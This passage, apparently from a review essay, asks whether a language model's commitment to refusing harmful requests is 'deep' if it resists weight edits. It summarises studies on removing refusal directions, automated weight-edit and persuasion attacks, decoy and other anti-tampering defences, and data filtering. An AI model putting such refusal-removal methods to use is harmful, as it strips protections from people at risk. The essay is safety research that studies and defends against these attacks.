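Suppose a developer says that its model is deeply committed to refusing requests about poisons. If depth depends on what can happen to the model, the claim assumes, without saying so, that access to the model stays the same, and an outsider who accepted the claim has to give it up when access changes. If depth and dependability are separate, the claim may still be true after the change, but it was never enough to justify relying on the model. The outsider also has to find out who can change the weights or settings of the copy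 in question.

The two views often lead to the same decision, since neither gives a reason to expect a published model's refusals to stop a determined poisoner. They differ more in what a company can claim. Suppose testers find that a small edit removes a closed model's refusals, and the company responds by hiring more security guards. This makes the refusals more dependable. On the relative view, it may also make the commitment deeper, and the company could truthfully advertise that without training the model any further.

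They also differ about copies of the same model held by different users. A hospital might download an open model, check that the file is the original, and run it on locked servers where staff can only type to it. Other people may have removed the refusals from thousands of other copies, but they can't edit this one. The hospital should care mainly about input robustness and the effects of any fine-tuning it does. If it knew only that open models' commitments are shallow, it might reject a model that would serve it well. The relative view can avoid this mistake, but only if commitments in the same weights count as deep in the hospital and shallow elsewhere.

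Someone who uses an open model through an unfamiliar website knows less about the model, because the site may be running an altered copy. The review describes research on identifying models and tracing how people have modified them. One method is to give a model a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies it, but common modifications can make current watermarks undetectable. So this user can't safely assume that published results for the original model, on either standard, apply to the one on the site.

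The people with the most at stake may never use the model. If someone wants to poison a town's water, the residents have no say in which copy that person runs. Once the weights are public, even reliable refusals in the original model give residents little protection. Their safety depends on how much the model can help a poisoner, how hard its refusals are to remove, and how well the town guards its waterworks.

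## Edit resistance without commitment

Suppose a chat model ends every reply with "Happy to help!" It picked up the phrase from customer service transcripts, and nobody cares about it. Engineers have tried hundreds of edits to remove it from the weights, but each time either the phrase survives or the model stops writing sensible English. Yet if users ask the model to leave the phrase out, it does.

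If depth meant resistance to editing, this would be one of the deepest commitments in any language model, far deeper than the refusals that people routinely remove. That is hard to believe, because the model drops it on request.

A defender of the edit standard can reply that the phrase is a habit, not a commitment, and that edit resistance measures depth only in commitments. This is reasonable, but it concedes that we need some other way to tell whether a behaviour is a commitment. The obvious ways, such as checking whether it holds under pressure and extends to new cases, involve testing the model before anyone edits it.

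The plain input standard has a similar weakness. If the phrase appeared whatever users typed, it would meet that standard perfectly and still be a tic. For both kinds of resistance, it matters why the behaviour is hard to change.

### Sixteen ways to refuse a chemistry question

Real models can come fairly close to the invented one. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked why one direction in a model's activations has so much control over refusal. Part of the reason may be that refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. If every example trains the model towards the same first word, the examples push it in roughly the same direction, and what it learns is concentrated in a few directions.

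Labunets measured this concentration by "stable rank". For the opening words of a set of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the fraction that begin with the most common word. If 40 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If half of them do, it is 2, and if they divide evenly among eight opening words, it is 8. For activations, the stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest. Three directions with strengths 3, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because the strongest direction contributes 9 of the 11 in the sum.

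In the main experiment, Labunets trained copies of a model with about a billion weights to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. One copy trained on refusals that all opened with the same word, and others trained on refusals with 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Training stopped when a copy refused at least 60% of the questions. Labunets then suppressed a single refusal direction while each copy ran. The copies trained on more varied openings kept more of their refusals, and their activations had a higher stable rank. A separate test with harmful requests and no extra training showed a similar but weaker pattern.

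The model had no reason to refuse the chemistry questions, so it would be odd to say that the copy with sixteen openings was more deeply committed to withholding chemistry than the copy with one. The copy with sixteen had only learned more ways to decline the questions, which made its refusals harder to remove.

The evidence is limited to one small family of models and to English. Labunets suppressed activations instead of editing weights and didn't test suppressing several directions at once, which might undo the advantage. The paper says variety alone is "unlikely a complete defense".

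Varied wording might still deepen a value if the wording varied because the reasons did. "That dose could kill her" and "He hasn't agreed to this" not only open a refusal differently but also point to different problems with a request. A model trained on many such refusals might learn to look for danger and lack of consent in cases it has never seen. Nguyen and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since Llama withstood many more harmful prompts when its training examples included reasoning.

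Labunets used short phrases, so the study doesn't test this. A better test would train one copy of a model on sixteen phrasings of the same refusal, with no reasons given, and another on sixteen refusals that open with the same words but give different reasons. If the second copy did better on unfamiliar requests but lost its refusals more easily to an edit, then whatever made the value deeper, in the sense of applying to more requests, would be unrelated to whatever made it hard to remove.

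### Making refusal harder to find

Two recent defences aim to make models resist weight edits. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (September 2026), Muhamed, Diab and Smith present one that uses a decoy, so that someone trying to remove refusal tends to remove something else. They tested it most thoroughly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the defence, the best of 200 automated weight edits made the model comply with 88.7% of harmful requests, compared with 18% for the best edit with the defence. The defence lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test only from 68.1% to 66.8%. Installing it takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the search for good settings.

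By the edit standard, those two minutes made the model's commitment much deeper, but the decoy seems to make refusal harder to find and remove without strengthening the commitment itself. A simple attempt to suppress refusal while the model ran succeeded only 1.8% of the time. An attacker who kept searching for up to eight rounds succeeded 65% of the time, even against a version of the defence with several decoys. Against the best of the other defences in that test, the attacker's success rate was only slightly lower, at 58%.

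The defence also changed how some models behaved when nobody had tampered with them, so it isn't pure disguise. Yi-1.5-9B's compliance with plain harmful requests, for example, fell from 27% to 5%. But an automated attack that rewords requests persuasively still worked on the defended Llama model 37.5% of the time, down from 55.1%. For that model, persuasion apparently now worked better than the automated weight edit.

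A defence from November 2026 weakens the signal that an editor looks for instead of adding a false one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared it with six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using four kinds of weight edit and one attack that writes the opening of the model's reply. Their score is the product of 1 minus the average harmfulness, the worst of three measures of behaviour (coherence, answering the question asked, and not refusing harmless requests), and the share of general knowledge that the model retains.

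With the new defence, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.87, compared with 0.47 without it. Its average harmfulness was about 0.075, its worst behaviour measure was 0.936, and it lost no general knowledge, so its score was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936. Across all eight models, the new defence averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence and 0.469 for no defence.

This case is in one way cleaner than the decoy, because the training targets were the original model's own refusals and its own answers to harmless requests. If the training worked perfectly, the model would treat each ordinary request as it had before, and the main difference would appear only when someone edited it. But the training also trained the model to refuse after it had begun a helpful reply. That may have made the commitment deeper in Qi and colleagues' sense, but a tester can measure this separate improvement without an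 edit.

The scoring method also shows that a damaged model can seem resistant to editing. One older defence reduced harmfulness to 0.003 on a small Llama model, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. Another reached 0.007 on a small Gemma model that answered the question it was asked only 17% of the time. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark excluded badly damaged models for a similar reason. If an editor gets nothing useful out of a model, the model may have a firm commitment or may just be broken.

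Brugere and colleagues didn't test their defence against fine-tuning or an attacker who keeps adapting to the defended model. They say it makes certain attacks harder but doesn't make removal impossible.

### Missing knowledge

The models that resisted tampering longest had no refusals to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had trained them without text about dangerous biology. The stronger of their two filters discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the milder filter used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

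These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider that a large amount in absolute terms. They think the harder part for an attacker would be getting good enough data, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, let alone to refuse. The filtering left them without certain knowledge. Someone who has never learned to pick a lock can't be talked into picking one, whether or not she is honest.

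In another experiment, they had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, based on summaries of research papers. The filtered models did well when given the summaries along with the questions. By contrast, a model with a commitment against helping would more likely have known the answer and withheld it. Adding a safeguard after training stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but no combination of filter and safeguard withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

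Filtering also seems to work poorly on values. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which other researchers filtered out toxic and other harmful text, then gave the models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. One suggested explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly on propensities, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model can have them without any precise knowledge, but that it can keep out detailed scientific facts because these come from relatively few documents.

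Missing information may not explain all the resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports rewriting some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing any of its outputs. Under attack, the rewritten model recovered the harmful material more slowly than the filtered model did.

A toy example shows how two models can behave identically but learn at different speeds. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply every input by 6, and so do weights of 6 and 1. In a standard training step, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so their product changes in proportion to the sum of their squares. That sum is 4 + 9 = 13 for the first pair and 36 + 1 = 37 for the second, so the second pair's product changes almost three times as fast.

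If the same is true of refusals, two models could answer every possible request identically and still differ in how well they resist fine-tuning. If depth is edit resistance, the more resistant model has the deeper commitment, but the extra depth would affect what it does only if someone changed its weights.

### Resistance that comes from integration

A defender of the edit standard could fairly object to these examples. The decoy hides refusal, the filter removes knowledge, and the unremovable phrase is hard to remove only by stipulation. Perhaps resistance should count only when it comes from integration, that is, when an editor can't remove the value because so much else in the model depends on the same mechanism.

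This is a better standard, but edit resistance alone doesn't show that a model meets it. Muhamed and colleagues found that one rival defence limited the best weight edit to 1.3%, and they suggest that its training may have spread refusal across many weights. Even if it did, refusal can be spread across many weights without being integrated.

Testers would therefore need to find out where the resistance comes from. Ignorance is the easiest source to recognise, because they can supply the missing facts and see whether the model uses them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a good test for hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous material. Ten examples about cooking can't teach a model virology, so if its knowledge of virology returns, the model must have retained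 it. O'Brien and colleagues did a similar test by fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. The models trained on filtered data learned nothing dangerous from it, whereas safeguards added after training quickly stopped working.

For a value, the signs might look like this. The table gives predictions, not findings.

| Source of the resistance | Before anyone changes the weights | When someone tries to change them |
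|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model helps once a user supplies the missing facts | Unrelated training changes nothing, but training on the subject slowly builds the ability |
| Concealment | The model behaves much as it did before the developer hardened it | A longer search finds an edit that removes the refusals and little else |
| Integration | The value affects the model's warnings, plans and judgements as well as its refusals | Every method that removes the refusals also weakens those related behaviours |

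The kind of integration also matters, because a trait can be hard to remove without being important. Some clothes shops attach ink tags that ruin a coat if a thief forces them off, but the tag isn't an important part of the coat. A developer could similarly arrange for any edit that removes "Happy to help!" from the model that says it to ruin the model's arithmetic as well. No useful edit could then remove the phrase, but it would still be trivial. Aydin and colleagues hope for a model that couldn't function without its values, but such a model might be no better than this one if its values were tied only to its abilities.

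A value's links to other behaviour suggest that it is deep only if that behaviour serves the same end. If a model refuses to help a poisoner because it values people's safety, it should also mention the asbestos in a renovation plan and question a dose that looks too high. Testers can look for this behaviour in the original model, so they can find most of the evidence without editing it.

An edit can still provide evidence about whether the refusals, the warnings and the questions about doses come from one concern for people's safety or from three separate habits. If many different ways of removing the refusals also reduce the warnings, and control edits of the same size don't, a single concern becomes more likely. But this evidence comes from what else changes when the refusals are removed, not from how hard they are to remove, so a tester could get it from a model whose refusals were easy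 to remove.

### When the value is wrong

Developers make mistakes about values, and resistance to change protects those mistakes as much as it protects good values. Suppose a company trains a model to protect children, but the model instead learns to refuse any question about a child's body, including a father's question about his daughter's rash. With an ordinary model, the company could correct this by training on better examples. If the value withstood every change to the weights, the company would have to build a new model or work around the old one.

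A less visible mistake could be worse. If a model had learned to favour whoever was paying for it, its developers might not notice for a year, and by then other companies might depend on the model.

Once a model is publicly released, the developer can't update the copies that other people have downloaded, but a hospital that runs its own copy can still correct a bad refusal in it. If nobody could edit the model, the hospital couldn't make that correction either.

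How serious the conflict is depends on where the resistance comes from. A developer that hides refusal behind a decoy can keep the original weights, correct those and install the decoy again. The defence by Muhamed and colleagues assumes that attackers don't have the original weights, so only the developer could do this. Missing knowledge is also fairly easy to restore for people who have a good use for it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the material that was filtered out.

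Integration leaves the developer with the fewest options, because the value is tied to so much of the model's behavior and there may be no earlier version of the model without it. So the kind of resistance that is arguably the best evidence of depth would also cause the most trouble if the value turned out to be wrong.

This is a reason for caution about building such models, but it doesn't show that edit resistance is a bad measure of depth, because a deep commitment can be a bad one. A man can have a deep contempt for foreigners, and everyone around him may wish it were easier to remove. If edit resistance were what makes a commitment deep, deep commitments in models would sometimes be dangerous, as they are in people.

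The same mistake is possible in the other direction. People who worry about poisoners have good reason to want refusals that survive editing, but wanting this doesn't make those refusals deep. On Wednesday, the company wants its rule about children to be hard to remove. If it discovers on Thursday that the rule was a mistake, it will want the rule to be easy to remove. The weights are the same on both days, and so is the model's commitment, by any standard we use.
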